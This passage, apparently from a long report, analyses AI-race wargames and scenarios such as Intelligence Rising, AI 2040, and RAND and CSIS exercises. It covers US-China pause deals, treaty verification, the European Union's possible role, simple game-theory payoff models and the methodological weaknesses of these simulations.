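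A vague guarantee could still be useful in a game if it persuaded the weaker side to wait one more turn, but it would be much less reliable in the real world, where that side could spend years looking for gaps in it.

### A treaty on paper

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in 2026, describes a much more detailed agreement. It is a written scenario, so its writers decide how every government responds. Unlike *AI 2027*, which made a prediction, it recommends a course of action. Under its Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The successful American-led game resembled this plan.

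In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, the two countries agree to a verified ban on runaway "intelligence explosions", in which AI rapidly improves itself, but neither gives up AI altogether. AI progress is still fast by ordinary standards even with the slowdown, since only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. The deal is easier to accept because both countries can expect enormous economic benefits while they wait.

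Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a common danger would not settle whether the United States or China ends up stronger. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the front. Friedman thinks these are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

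The American-led game does not resolve this objection, because its cautious president already wanted the pause. The game could not show whether a more typical administration would make sacrifices for one. The claim that China would take almost any deal also conflicts with Friedman's view of Beijing. A better test would give the American president a sceptical Congress, have specialists on China play the Chinese leadership, and let both sides reject the terms.

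Cheating is also a problem in the written scenario Plan A, where a secret project has to stay hidden and progress fast enough to win. Plan A puts the chance of doing both below 10 percent and concludes that a covert project would not be worth attempting. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China might gain just by slowing the United States down, even if its own secret project failed. The objection is a good one if China expects to avoid detection for years or to face only a mild response. China would gain much less if the United States quickly discovered the project and resumed the race with its lead intact.

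Verification might also fail if dangerous AI systems don't need huge data centres, because plans for an AI treaty usually rely on tracking chips and checking what their owners use them for. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader expected researchers to find a method efficient enough to run a superhuman system on modest hardware. To prevent this, the reader wanted to restrict the publication of AI research and have the United States and China station officials in each other's laboratories. Another reader pointed out that both governments would then learn of any such method and could use it in secret. Kokotajlo replied that Plan A already includes significant attempts to slow the development of better algorithms, and was open to stronger restrictions if politicians would support them.

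Intelligence Rising reduces verification to a facilitator's estimate of how easy it is to cheat. This can show players that verification matters, but it can't help them choose between counting chips and inspecting laboratories. To compare those methods, a game would need inspectors with their own role sheets and a cheating player with a specific number of chips to hide.

### Can a deal wait until the end?

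In the facilitators' experience, races in Intelligence Rising often lead to negotiations near the end of the game, especially when the players portray American and Chinese leaders realistically. Under time pressure, the teams usually fail to find terms that satisfy both states, and they often break the agreements they do draft.

Compressed time in the simulations exaggerates how hard it is to reach an agreement. *The Scramble*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts two ways governments might deal with superintelligence. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to put into effect, whereas the Cuban Missile Crisis lasted thirteen days. According to the essay, a president who has just begun to take superintelligence seriously is likely to face something much closer to the missile crisis. Thirteen simulated days pass in about half a minute in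 Intelligence Rising and in a little over four minutes in the Munich format. Negotiators in a real crisis would be exhausted and frightened, but they would have time to read a draft agreement.

A treaty that took as long as the Nonproliferation Treaty would need two and a half of the six turns in the game Intelligence Rising. Players would have to start by the fourth turn to have it in force by the end, and it would have to survive at least one American presidential election. Players tend not to notice how much their early choices limit what they can agree to later, and by the time the danger is obvious to everyone, it is too late for such a treaty.

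Late talks may also fail because of distrust rather than timing. Teams that trust each other can settle their differences in the middle of the game, so those still bargaining at the end are disproportionately teams that distrust each other. Starting early doesn't guarantee that an agreement will hold, either. Players built up the Singapore Agreement over six simulated years, but it had no arbiter, and the American team let Alphabet break it once China was close to winning.

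The American-led pause suggests that late bargaining can sometimes succeed. The AI Futures Project's exercises normally begin when superintelligence is already near. If this one did too, the United States obtained a successful pause very late, because it was the strongest player and wanted one, and the others had little reason to refuse. Evenly matched, suspicious rivals probably can't build trust and a verification system in the last few months, but a dominant power that has decided to stop may still be able to get the others to stop too.

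Organisers could test this by giving some groups a complete draft treaty and a working inspection system at the start of the final crisis, and giving others neither. All groups would have the same time to negotiate. If the prepared groups reached agreements that survived the defection check, governments could do much of the useful work before they were ready to sign anything. If the prepared groups failed as often as the others, the obstacle would more likely be what each side feared or wanted, which better drafting would not change.

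## What can the EU do in these games?

When simulated powers agreed to slow AI down, the terms depended on what the United States and China would accept. The European Union can influence those terms only if a game's designers include it as a player, and designers have disagreed about whether to do so. The EU has a large market, strict AI rules and the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. But it has no leading AI developer, and its 27 member states often have to agree before it can act.

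### A seat gained and lost

One of the three players in the Cambridge game that ended in 2035 with China preparing a city on Mars played the EU's president. The free-form games of that period also offered roles in other supranational bodies, such as the United Nations, and in campaign groups and think tanks. Many of the actions players tried, such as regulating AI products and data or negotiating shared access to hardware, would have suited a European player. Avin and colleagues describe how the world looked at the end of the three-president game but not what the European player did.

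The later structured game had no European player because its designers wanted to study relations between the two leading AI powers. They also found that actors with neither advanced AI research nor authority over it had few actions available and little effect on the outcome. That is a good reason to leave such a role out of a teaching game, since players learn little from watching others for four hours.

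The EU's apparent inactivity in these games is weak evidence that the real EU doesn't matter. A game built around a technology tree gives most of its rewards to teams with researchers, so a regulator will look idle. The real EU has some authority over foreign developers, who must follow its laws to sell there. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that they concentrated on powerful actors and left out more marginal points of view.

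### What Europe could bargain with

The EU's single market has about 440 million consumers and accounts for about 17 percent of the world's economic output. In *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to use this market as leverage. The EU can bargain directly, for example by offering American companies access in return for a guarantee that Europeans can use their best models. The EU made Switzerland accept the free movement of people in exchange for partial access to its market. The EU can also pass a law. If building a separate European version of a model costs too much, a company may follow European rules everywhere, which is known as the Brussels effect. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI.

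This power is probably greatest early in a race, when companies still need customers for products such as chatbots. A company about to finish radically transformative AI may not plan to sell it at all. If its players think the winner will determine the world's future, they are unlikely to pause to protect a sixth of their market.

Europe's position in the chip supply chain looks stronger. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the smallest patterns on chips. Almost every advanced AI chip depends on them. The laser alone has 457,329 unique parts, and Nikon and Canon spent billions without managing to build a competing machine. The Dutch government's block on exports of these machines to China significantly slowed the country's progress in advanced chipmaking.

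But the Dutch government did this under American pressure, so the episode is better evidence of American than European power. ASML also relies on American technology, which lets Washington influence its exports. The EU could threaten to restrict the older machines that China still buys, though China might retaliate against European trade and would have even more reason to build its own. To threaten the United States, the EU would have to do something as drastic as refusing to maintain the machines in Taiwan. Negele and colleagues discuss this only as an extreme hypothetical, because Europe depends on the United States for security, cloud services and energy. A ban on new machines would also leave existing data centres running, so it wouldn't have much effect in a game unless the turns were fairly long.

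Alliance ties give a European player access to American leaders, but they don't guarantee good treatment. The Biden administration drew up rules, since revoked, that would have limited chip exports to most EU member states but not all. An American player could divide Europe the same way.

Mediation may suit the EU best. *AI Preparedness*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes that Europe develop tools to verify AI agreements and offer them in the role of international broker. The tools would include logs that nobody can secretly alter and methods of tracking hardware. Teams in Intelligence Rising rarely spend an action on inspections, but a European player who isn't in the AI race could start building an inspection system in the first turn.

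China might reasonably object that its inspector was allied to its rival. The Centre for Future Generations also recommends a coalition with Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India, but all of these except India are American allies too. Someone playing China would have to say which European inspectors, if any, it would admit to its data centres. Readers can't learn this from the think tank's written scenarios. The writers started with nine yes-or-no conditions, such as whether AI can greatly speed up AI research, and discarded those of the 512 possible combinations that they considered implausible, inconsistent or irrelevant. Only one condition, a binding agreement including the United States, the EU and China, directly involves a European decision, and it assumes that the EU has already been included.

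### Why the others may ignore it

In 2025, European models were six to twelve months behind American and Chinese ones, according to Negele and colleagues. Europe had about 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with roughly 75 percent in the United States. In the AI Futures Project's "Optimal China" game, a Chinese government with perhaps twice Europe's share of computing capacity could not get the United States to pause. A European government asking for a pause would have even less to offer in return.

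The EU is also slow to act because it relies on consensus in geopolitical crises and its members control defence, intelligence and most export decisions. By the time European governments agree on a response, the players with laboratories may have moved on to another generation of AI.

Washington and Beijing may therefore prefer to make a bilateral deal and inform Europe afterwards. In *Europe 2031*, a written scenario by Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, a French policy worker waits in a Washington bathroom in March 2031 while six people down the corridor decide Europe's future. She suspects that nothing she told them will matter. Juijn and colleagues want Europe to invest far more in AI and wrote the scene as a warning, so it isn't evidence of how likely exclusion is.

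A bilateral deal between the United States and China would still leave out European data centres, much as the Singapore Agreement at first left out companies that had no players. A European player could demand a part in the inspections in return for closing that gap, though the two powers might find it easier to threaten Europe than to include it. Designers who want to study exclusion have to give the EU a seat and let the other players decide whether to talk to it.

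### Europe as a role sheet

The venture capital firm Contrary wrote *EU & Global Coalition* for one of its events. It is the role sheet for the European bloc in Contrary's five-team game. To win, the team must establish enforceable international rules, keep Europe relevant in the AI economy, hold its coalition together and prevent a catastrophe. Four scores track the team's progress.

| Score | Starting value | What changes it |
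|---|---|---|
| Regulatory authority | 70 | The AI Act, treaties and the adoption of European standards |
| Economic relevance | 40 | Talent, computing power and growth from AI |
| Coalition strength | 60 | Unity among EU members and ties to Britain, Japan, South Korea and others |
| Stability | 65 | The chance of avoiding an arms race, a war or a failure to control AI |

The team has to trade its scores off against each other. The sheet's warning for regulatory authority below 40 is "you're just writing papers". Tougher rules might raise that score but drive away the companies that economic relevance depends on. European leaders face a similar conflict, and at a summit in Dublin in November they discussed both boosting Europe's AI industry and dealing with AI's risks, according to Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026).

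The sheet also describes the team's bargaining position with companies and other governments. The leading AI company, OpenBrain, resents European rules but needs European customers. Its safety-focused rival, Prometheus, helped write parts of the AI Act and could lend the team technical credibility. The American government is an ally but would rather make a deal with China without the EU. China offers tempting access to its market, but according to the sheet, its promises on AI governance "are not credible".

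Two design choices affect how strong Europe looks. The sheet strengthens the team by giving it the use of Britain's AI testing institute, although Britain left the EU in 2020 and could refuse a request from Brussels. It weakens the team by leaving out ASML. On the sheet, Europe depends on other countries' hardware, and its investment in chips will take three years, or six turns, to produce results. Adding ASML and removing the British institute would make the team worse at testing AI but much better at threatening to slow it down.

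### What European officials did in RAND's exercises

RAND Europe used its "Day After" method in Germany, the Netherlands and France, working with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Fifteen to twenty senior officials took part in each country. Each group played a national cabinet, so these exercises provide evidence about European governments but not about the EU acting as one power.

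The crisis involved FlowGPT, an invented AI model whose developer had received public money and government support. Criminals were using the model for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model with few safety restrictions. It was open-weight, so anyone could download and run it. The government could pressure FlowGPT's developer, but that would not affect copies of the new model.

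Shamir and colleagues report that officials struggled to decide when a growing number of attacks became a national crisis. Acting against FlowGPT would also mean admitting that the government had backed the wrong project, and would damage a company it regarded as a strategic asset. Officials had no reliable way to test the model, so they had to depend on the developer's possibly biased account of its risks. Proposals for protecting critical infrastructure included restricting access to the model and simulating attacks on important systems.

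The officials were also unsure whether to share intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, including with possible adversaries. They saw the crisis as an opportunity to get money and political support for lasting improvements. Their priorities for the future were:

- agreed thresholds for declaring an AI incident a national crisis
- regular reviews of how exposed government systems and critical infrastructure are to AI-enabled attacks
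- the government's own technical capacity to evaluate AI
- specific, practical warnings for the people and organisations most at risk
- international arrangements that governments can activate quickly
- a dependable flow of information from developers, with public funding and contracts as leverage.

The conflict over FlowGPT is the most useful result for anyone designing a European role. Games tend to portray Europe as a regulator with no company to protect. Once these officials had a national champion, they were tempted to protect it, just as the governments in Intelligence Rising were tempted to protect theirs. The scenario's writers created that conflict, but European governments do want to build such companies. The officials' difficulty suggests that success would make those governments less impartial as regulators and mediators.

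The officials also thought international negotiations would be too slow during the crisis. Their judgement is credible because they do such work, but each session had only one country's cabinet, so the officials did not have to negotiate with other governments. If Germany declared a national crisis and France did not, the two governments might give FlowGPT's developer conflicting instructions. A joint session could show whether they would notice the conflict in time.

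### How the EU rehearses its own crises

The EU's own exercises concentrate on this kind of coordination. It held its first ministerial tabletop exercise on cyber defence in September 2017, according to EUISS's *An insight into crisis scenarios, simulations and exercises*. In June 2026 about 5,000 experts spent two days responding to simulated cyberattacks on railways and ports. The European Commission's *EU-wide cyber exercise tests response to attacks on rail and maritime networks* (2026) describes the exercise as the first EU-wide test of a plan that assigns roles in a cyber crisis. Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine also took part, according to The Brussels Times' *Rail and port attacks drive EU's first cyber defence test* (2026). A month-long exercise that autumn dealt with a "hybrid" crisis, which combines different kinds of threat, according to The Brussels Times' *EU crisis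 exercise simulates 'hybrid threats' across borders* (2026).

These exercises test whether Europeans can carry out a plan together, while a game about an AI treaty has to test whether they can agree on one and get others to accept it. Bath Spa University presented a method for testing AI rules and treaties through simulation at a session in Geneva in July. The session's description, ITU's *Testing AI Governance Before Deployment* (2026), argues that such agreements have no equivalent of the tabletop exercise. That overstates the gap, since one online game of Intelligence Rising exposed several holes in the Singapore Agreement. But that game had no European player, and simulations using Bath Spa's method would be a good place to include one.

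### Twenty-seven governments in one chair

A single player representing the EU can decide in two minutes to restrict exports of chip equipment, fine Alphabet and offer inspectors to China. No real European official has all those powers. The Commission helps enforce the AI Act and negotiates trade agreements, but the Dutch government decides what ASML may export. Most EU laws need the support of at least 15 governments representing 65 percent of the population, and most foreign policy decisions need the agreement of all 27.

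Giving every EU government its own player would solve this problem but make the game too slow to play. If 27 ministers each spoke for two minutes, they would take 54 minutes, which is about three and a half simulated years in Intelligence Rising. Designers therefore have to choose which parts of Europe's politics to leave out.

If the American team asks Europe to stop servicing the older chip machines that China already has, a single European player can weigh the request against the risk of Chinese retaliation and answer at once. This setup suits a short game about whether Europe's market or chip equipment could change a US-China deal. But Europe may be less united than a single player, so the result is best read as the most that Europe could achieve.

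If the European players represented individual member states, the American team would have to choose whom to approach. The Americans could press the Dutch player in private, while a German player worried about exports to China and a French player demanded access to American models in return. The Europeans might still be arguing when the turn ended, and the delay would result from their own decisions rather than a penalty in the rules. Four large countries can block most EU laws, so even a small team can realistically prevent a decision. A small team is less useful for showing how the EU reaches a decision, because the absent governments can't object.

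A Commission player with limited authority takes up only one seat. The player could open an investigation into an AI company or propose a law without much help, but the facilitator would have to decide whether the member states accepted a ban on chip equipment. Intelligence Rising already uses an extra dice roll to represent opposition in Congress, and a similar roll could represent a reluctant European government, but the facilitator would then set the odds based on their own view of European unity.

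For a game about bargaining with the United States and China, the best compromise is probably a Commission player and a Dutch player, with a French or German player if there is room. This leaves most of the 27 member governments unrepresented, but it allows the EU's players to disagree about the American offer and allows one of them to accept it without telling the others.

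## How much of the result comes from the rules and the players?

The result of a role-playing simulation depends on the incentives researchers want to study, the rules the designers wrote and the people who happened to play. For example, a game with separate players for the European Commission and the Dutch government may end differently from one with a single European president, even if the same people take part. Someone who watches only one game cannot separate the effects of the incentives, the rules and the players.

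Suppose a team in Intelligence Rising deploys radically transformative AI without knowing whether it is safe. The players may fear what a rival would do with the technology, as a real government might. They may want to win the game, since under the rules a team wins by finishing such a system safely and gains nothing by waiting. Or they may think that real presidents and technology executives are reckless, and play them that way. The move looks the same in each case, so to tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change the rules or the players and see whether teams still deploy.

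### One rule about safety

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising found that the danger grew when several teams finished their AI systems at about the same time. This result comes almost entirely from the rule that gives each system its own safety roll. If each system has an independent 0.7 chance of being safe (an illustrative figure), the chance of a good ending is 0.70 with one deployer, 0.49 with two and 0.34 with three.

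The designers could reasonably have chosen a different rule. If all the companies trained their systems in similar ways, the systems might share the same flaw, so that either all of them were safe or none were. The chance of a good ending would then stay at 0.70 however many teams deployed. It would also stay at 0.70 if the first system could block all later ones, because only the first system's safety would matter. With three deployers, the choice of rule can double the chance of a good ending. Players who come away believing that close races are deadly have learned the designers' assumption, which may be right but is not a finding of the game.

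If anything, the safety rule gives the second team a reason to wait, so it does not explain why teams deploy. That reason would not persuade a team that cares only about winning. The facilitators kept the core rules the same in all 43 games, so those games cannot show how much the wish to win contributed.

### When one number changes the game

Here are one team's payoffs, the values it places on each outcome, in a simple race between two teams in the same position.

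| The team's choice | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

A team gets more by racing whatever its rival does, because 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. In game theory, racing is said to "dominate" slowing down. Both teams therefore race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both slowed down, a situation known as the prisoner's dilemma.

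If the payoff for racing alone drops from 4 to 2, a team that expects its rival to slow down does better to slow down too, and get 3. Mutual restraint is now stable, meaning neither team would gain by abandoning it alone. Mutual racing is still stable as well, so each team has to guess what the other will do. If the chance that the rival slows down is *q*, slowing down is worth 3*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, so slowing down is better when *q* is above one half. If the payoff for racing alone were 2.9, restraint would still be stable, but a team would need to be about 91 percent sure that its rival would slow down.

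Most AI games do not give players a table like this, but their rules imply one. Designers raise the payoff for racing alone when they let a small lead become permanent, and lower it when they make secret research easy to detect. They can also raise the payoff for restraint by letting all the teams win together. The same players might therefore look like reckless competitors or careful diplomats, depending on the rules.

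### Two RAND models of the same race

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when two identical countries would cross this line. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one develops AGI and receives a payoff of *A*, while the other receives *B*. At equal speeds, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than half. Acceleration by either country reduces both payoffs by *c*, which represents dangers such as loss of control over AGI or a war between great powers.

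A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. It gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, mutual restraint is stable. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 5 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 5 = 1.

| What the countries do | Payoffs when *c* is 0.5 | Payoffs when *c* is 1.5 |
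|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 7.5 each | 7.5 each |
| One accelerates alone | 8 for that country, 6 for its rival | 7 for that country, 5 for its rival |
| Both accelerate | 7 each | 6 each |

A country can improve on 7.5 by accelerating alone only with the lower cost. In both columns, however, a country whose rival accelerates does better to follow, because the rival has already imposed the cost on both. Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries need ways to verify each other's restraint even when the danger is large enough to make restraint worthwhile.

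That conclusion depends on the assumption that a second accelerating country adds no further danger, which the paper lists among those that future work could change. Suppose *c* is 1.5 when one country accelerates but 3 when both do. Each country then gets 4.5 if both accelerate, but a country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates still gets 5, so it should hold back even if its rival races. The separate safety rolls in Intelligence Rising have a similar effect, because every extra deployer adds risk. Someone who played that game and someone who studied RAND's model could come away with different advice about a rival who refuses to stop because of this one assumption.

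*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, uses another simple model. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes. If either side does, the winner may lose control of it, which is a disaster for both. Let *W* be the value of winning safely and *D* the loss from a disaster. Building alone is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). If a disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, that threshold is 10 percent. Above the threshold, mutual restraint is stable. Some heads of AI companies put the risk at 10 percent or more, so the post argues that, by their own estimates, an agreement with China should be possible.

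The post also correctly points out that the threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, but the fear of losing still affects how much the two sides need to trust each other. If the chance of disaster is 20 percent, *W* is 1, *D* is 9, and losing is as bad as winning is good, a side should pause when it is at least 44 percent sure that its rival will too. If losing is five times as bad, it needs to be 71 percent sure. The guarantees of autonomy that the facilitators of Intelligence Rising recommend could therefore make a treaty easier to reach even without making AI safer.

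RAND's other paper on the race, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), gives the countries more ways to hurt each other. It begins with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would give them the fastest economic growth, but each side's best move is to sabotage the other. Root then adds repeated rounds, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that come from AGI breakthroughs, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable.

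The two papers differ most clearly on the effect of repetition. It worsens the rivalry in Root's model but can support restraint in the model by Abraham and colleagues, because a country that accelerates today can expect its rival to accelerate from then on. Comparing the models does not isolate the effect of repetition, since countries in Root's model can attack, while those in the other model can choose only how fast to go. In both models, a large enough shared danger can make cooperation possible. This agreement is reassuring because the available moves differ, although both models come from one institution and concern the same two powers.

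Repetition also helps less when everyone knows which round is last. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country has no reason to hold back in the final round, so countries can't reward good behaviour in the round before by promising to cooperate in the last one. The same applies to each earlier round. Abraham and colleagues avoid this by leaving it to chance whether AGI arrives in any given round. Intelligence Rising has six turns, but its facilitators could get closer to the model by rolling a die after each turn to decide whether the game continues.

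The pace of AI matters in the model as well. Let *p* be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, *C* the payoff in such a round if both countries hold back, and *F* the payoff for accelerating alone. If each country keeps to one strategy throughout, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − *p*) / *p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*.

With the lower cost in the table, the second bracket is 0.5. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, the payoff from restraint has to be only about 0.06 higher per round than the payoff from accelerating alone, but if the chance is 50 percent, it has to be 0.5 higher. With the higher cost, the bracket is negative, and faster progress makes restraint easier to sustain. So when designers speed up AI to make a game more gripping, they also make restraint easier or harder to sustain, depending on how dangerous they have made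 the technology.

### Who sat at the table

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks and rewards in the same way. Human players differ in how they see them, which is one of the best reasons for using human players. Participants in RAND's Two Moonshots exercises heard the same briefing and still disagreed about the danger. But the result then depends partly on what the players believe. An article in War on the Rocks calls wargame data fundamentally "human data" because players' careers and cultures affect how they judge risks and interpret events.

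The players of Intelligence Rising came mostly from a small part of the world and of society. Groups heard about the game by word of mouth, usually through networks of people interested in AI strategy and risk. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list 21 of the 43 games in Britain, seven in the United States, six in continental Europe, one in Singapore and eight online. None took place in China. At least 39 games included someone who worked in AI development or governance or was training to do so. People in such networks read the same books and forecasts, so the 43 games provide much less independent evidence than they would if the groups had come from different backgrounds.

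It is hard to say how this affects the results. People who worry about AI might be more willing to stop than ordinary officials, which would make it more striking that no team delayed deployment. But they have also heard many stories in which companies race towards disaster, and might act one out. It is easier to explain why a team champions safety in almost every game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the players' own views, or a cynical attempt to gain soft power.

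Western players were less comfortable in Chinese roles, but, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge, being comfortable in a role doesn't mean playing it accurately. An American can play an American president confidently and still be quite mistaken. When these players portrayed Beijing as careful and predictable, they may have been drawing on knowledge of its political system, a stereotype of patient Chinese planners, or the little information in the role sheet.

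The rules also made China look more predictable, because only the United States holds elections in the game. If each election had an even chance of changing the party in power, the first two elections would bring at least one change of party in 75 percent of games, while China's ruling party would stay the same whoever played it. Real Chinese policy can also change abruptly, but the game has no regular dice roll to represent this.

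Even Americans struggled to switch between playing presidents from the two parties, so if an agreement collapses after an election, a facilitator cannot tell whether the change of government or the acting caused it. Organisers could ask a different person to take over the role, preferably someone who has worked for the new president's party.

### Who kept the record

The three facilitators helped to design the game, ruled on the players' actions, supplied the evidence for the study and co-wrote it. People who have built a game around computing power and cybersecurity will tend to notice when these affect the outcome, and may also rule in ways that make them matter. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that the facilitators pushed the stories in particular directions, both "explicitly and implicitly", and that they were similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. They also recruited new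 facilitators through their own professional networks.

Better records would have limited the effect of the facilitators' expectations. Suppose ten of the 17 report forms mentioned a broken agreement. If nothing were known about the 26 games without a form, the total could be from 10 to 36 of the 43 games, or 23 to 84 percent. The facilitators' memories narrow this range, but people remember dramatic games better than dull ones and may be more likely to write them up.

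Gruetzemacher and colleagues answer some of these criticisms by arguing that players who know about AI make the story more realistic. That is a fair point about the technology, since AI researchers will probably invent better research strategies than randomly chosen citizens would. But they would not necessarily simulate Chinese diplomacy any better.

They also defend the rule that companies will outpace governments unless governments act early. They write that regulators took roughly a century to bring deaths from car accidents under control and left social media almost unregulated for more than a decade. These examples make the rule plausible, and they are better evidence that regulation comes late than the games are.

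Their reply about the pace of AI is stronger. They deliberately made progress fast in the technology tree they designed in 2020, and the tree turned out to be a surprisingly reasonable guide to the next four years. That is a good reply to critics who dismiss the whole game as fantasy, but it does not validate the rulings on treaties or elections.

Otherwise, Gruetzemacher and colleagues largely agree with their critics. They present their findings as facilitators' reflections and want teams elsewhere in the world to build and run their own games so that everyone can compare results. They have added facilitators since 2023, and a separate project uses surveys and interviews to measure how the game affects its players.

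### Changing one thing at a time

The most useful experiment would change the victory rule. Organisers could run some games under the present rules and others in which all the teams win if they reach the end without a disaster, keeping everything else the same. They would not need many games, because no team has yet delayed deployment under the present rules. If the new rule led 30 percent of deploying teams to wait, the chance of seeing no delay in ten games would be 0.7^10, or about 3 percent. Ten full games take around 46 hours. Organisers could save most of that time by giving every group the same prepared final turn, but the players would then miss the years of rivalry that might make them unwilling to stop.

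Organisers should randomly assign groups to versions of the game, since the groups most interested in cooperation might otherwise choose the cooperative one. They should assign whole groups and count each game as one observation, because people in the same game influence each other. They could also assign roles within each game at random, to make it less likely that the most aggressive players all end up in the same government. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI reports that it has run hundreds of simulations, so at least one organisation could run studies of this size.

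Organisers could test how much a portrayal of China depends on the players by giving Chinese and Western groups the same role sheet and starting position. If both groups made similar choices, the role sheet or the situation would probably explain them. If the choices differed, researchers should be much more careful with results from Western players alone. Chinese students in London may not make the choices Politburo members would, and Chinese officials might not speak freely in front of foreigners, but either group could point out mistakes that American players would miss.

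People who did not design or run the games should classify what happened in them. They would need definitions fixed in advance, such as how much secret research counts as defection, and should not know which version of the rules a group played. Two coders should work separately, but a high rate of agreement between them can be misleading. If each finds a race in 90 percent of games, they will agree 82 percent of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Researchers should report how far the agreement exceeds chance.

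Organisers should also publish their role sheets, the facilitator's rulings and the odds behind each roll. Contrary Research's European role sheet warns players that Chinese promises are not credible, so someone who read only a summary of the game might mistake the European team's distrust for a finding. Future players could read the secret objectives in published sheets, but organisers can release old versions once they have replaced them.

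### How well did CSIS's experiment work?

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two exercises from early 2023 that used several of these remedies. They dealt with AI in a military crisis between nuclear powers, not with a race to build AGI. The 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, all advised the fictional Green State. Its rival, Purple State, was in a dispute with Green's ally, Orange State. CSIS invented the countries to keep opinions about real ones out of the game, and wrote Purple's moves beforehand so the crisis would escalate whatever the players did.

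CSIS randomly assigned players to two groups with nearly identical briefings. One group knew the extent of Purple's AI capabilities. The other knew that Purple had AI but not how far it used AI in its decisions. In the first round, players chose three responses from a menu of 24. In the next two rounds, Purple launched limited strikes and then much wider ones. Players recommended a military response, chose which part of Purple's military network to attack and estimated the risk of nuclear escalation.

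The groups did not differ significantly in the kind or strength of their first-round responses, in their targets or in their estimates of nuclear risk. But when they recommended military responses in the third round, players who knew about Purple's AI preferred limited strikes, while those who did not preferred a more aggressive conventional attack. CSIS suggests that uncertainty about a rival's AI might tempt a country to test it by force.

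Both groups faced the same crisis and the same moves from Purple, and neither chose its own briefing, which rules out some alternative explanations. None of the Intelligence Rising findings comes from a comparison with these controls. CSIS reports that varying levels of AI capability had no observable effect on strategy, but that conclusion is broader than the design allows, because the experiment varied only what players knew about Purple's AI. To learn whether more capable AI changes strategy, CSIS would have to vary the capability too, as it recommends for future studies.

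The lack of differences is also weak evidence that knowledge has no effect. Each group had only 14 or 15 players, so even if 40 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other truly preferred an option, the expected gap would be about three people. The players in each room also talked to each other, so one persuasive colonel could have swayed everyone there. If each exercise used two rooms, the study recorded only four separate conversations.

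The one significant difference could also be a false alarm, because CSIS reports at least six comparisons. With six independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5 percent level would be about 26 percent. CSIS's explanation for the third-round result is plausible, but a new experiment should test it as its main prediction before anyone bases policy on it.

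CSIS reports that in the first round the informed group made 14 medium-strength choices, or 36 percent of its total, and the other group made 23, or 60 percent. These figures imply only 77 or 78 choices in all, but there should be 87 if 29 players each chose three responses. Some players may have missed the round or chosen fewer responses.

One of the headline findings results almost entirely from the menu of options. CSIS emphasises that no player relied on a single instrument of power, such as diplomacy or military force. But the menu contained six options for each of four instruments, so a player who picked three different options at random would combine at least two instruments 96 percent of the time. CSIS also reports that over 60 percent of players used "multiple" instruments, which is consistent with the first finding only if "multiple" means three. Random picks would include three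 instruments 43 percent of the time, so the players may have had some real preference for variety, but a much weaker one than the headline finding suggests.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame about cyber operations and nuclear weapons with 580 players, twenty times as many as CSIS had. The study began with three competing hypotheses: uncertainty about technology might lead to pre-emptive attacks, it might lead to restraint, or certainty might be the real danger because it encourages attacks on the other side's weapons. The researchers could therefore learn something from any clear result, whereas a study with a single hypothesis can easily be inconclusive.

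Researchers could do the same for inspections in an AI treaty. Reliable inspections might make players keep their promises by making cheating risky. They might make no difference if the players' distrust is about Taiwan. Or they might provoke an attack by revealing how far ahead the leader is. A study could randomly give half its groups reliable inspections, then have outside coders count the broken promises and the attacks on the leading team.

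## Do role-played decisions match real ones?

Students who acted out real disputes predicted the outcomes correctly about twice as often as game theorists did. But the disputes were small, and the students chose from a short list of possible outcomes. Randomly assigning players to different versions of a game can show why they behave as they do in it, but researchers have to compare games with real decisions to learn whether presidents and chief executives behave the same way.

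When Avin and colleagues, who designed Intelligence Rising, asked whether role-plays can forecast, they relied on experiments by Kesten Green, then at Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand, and J. Scott Armstrong. They had also adopted Armstrong's conditions for using role-play.

### Students against game theorists

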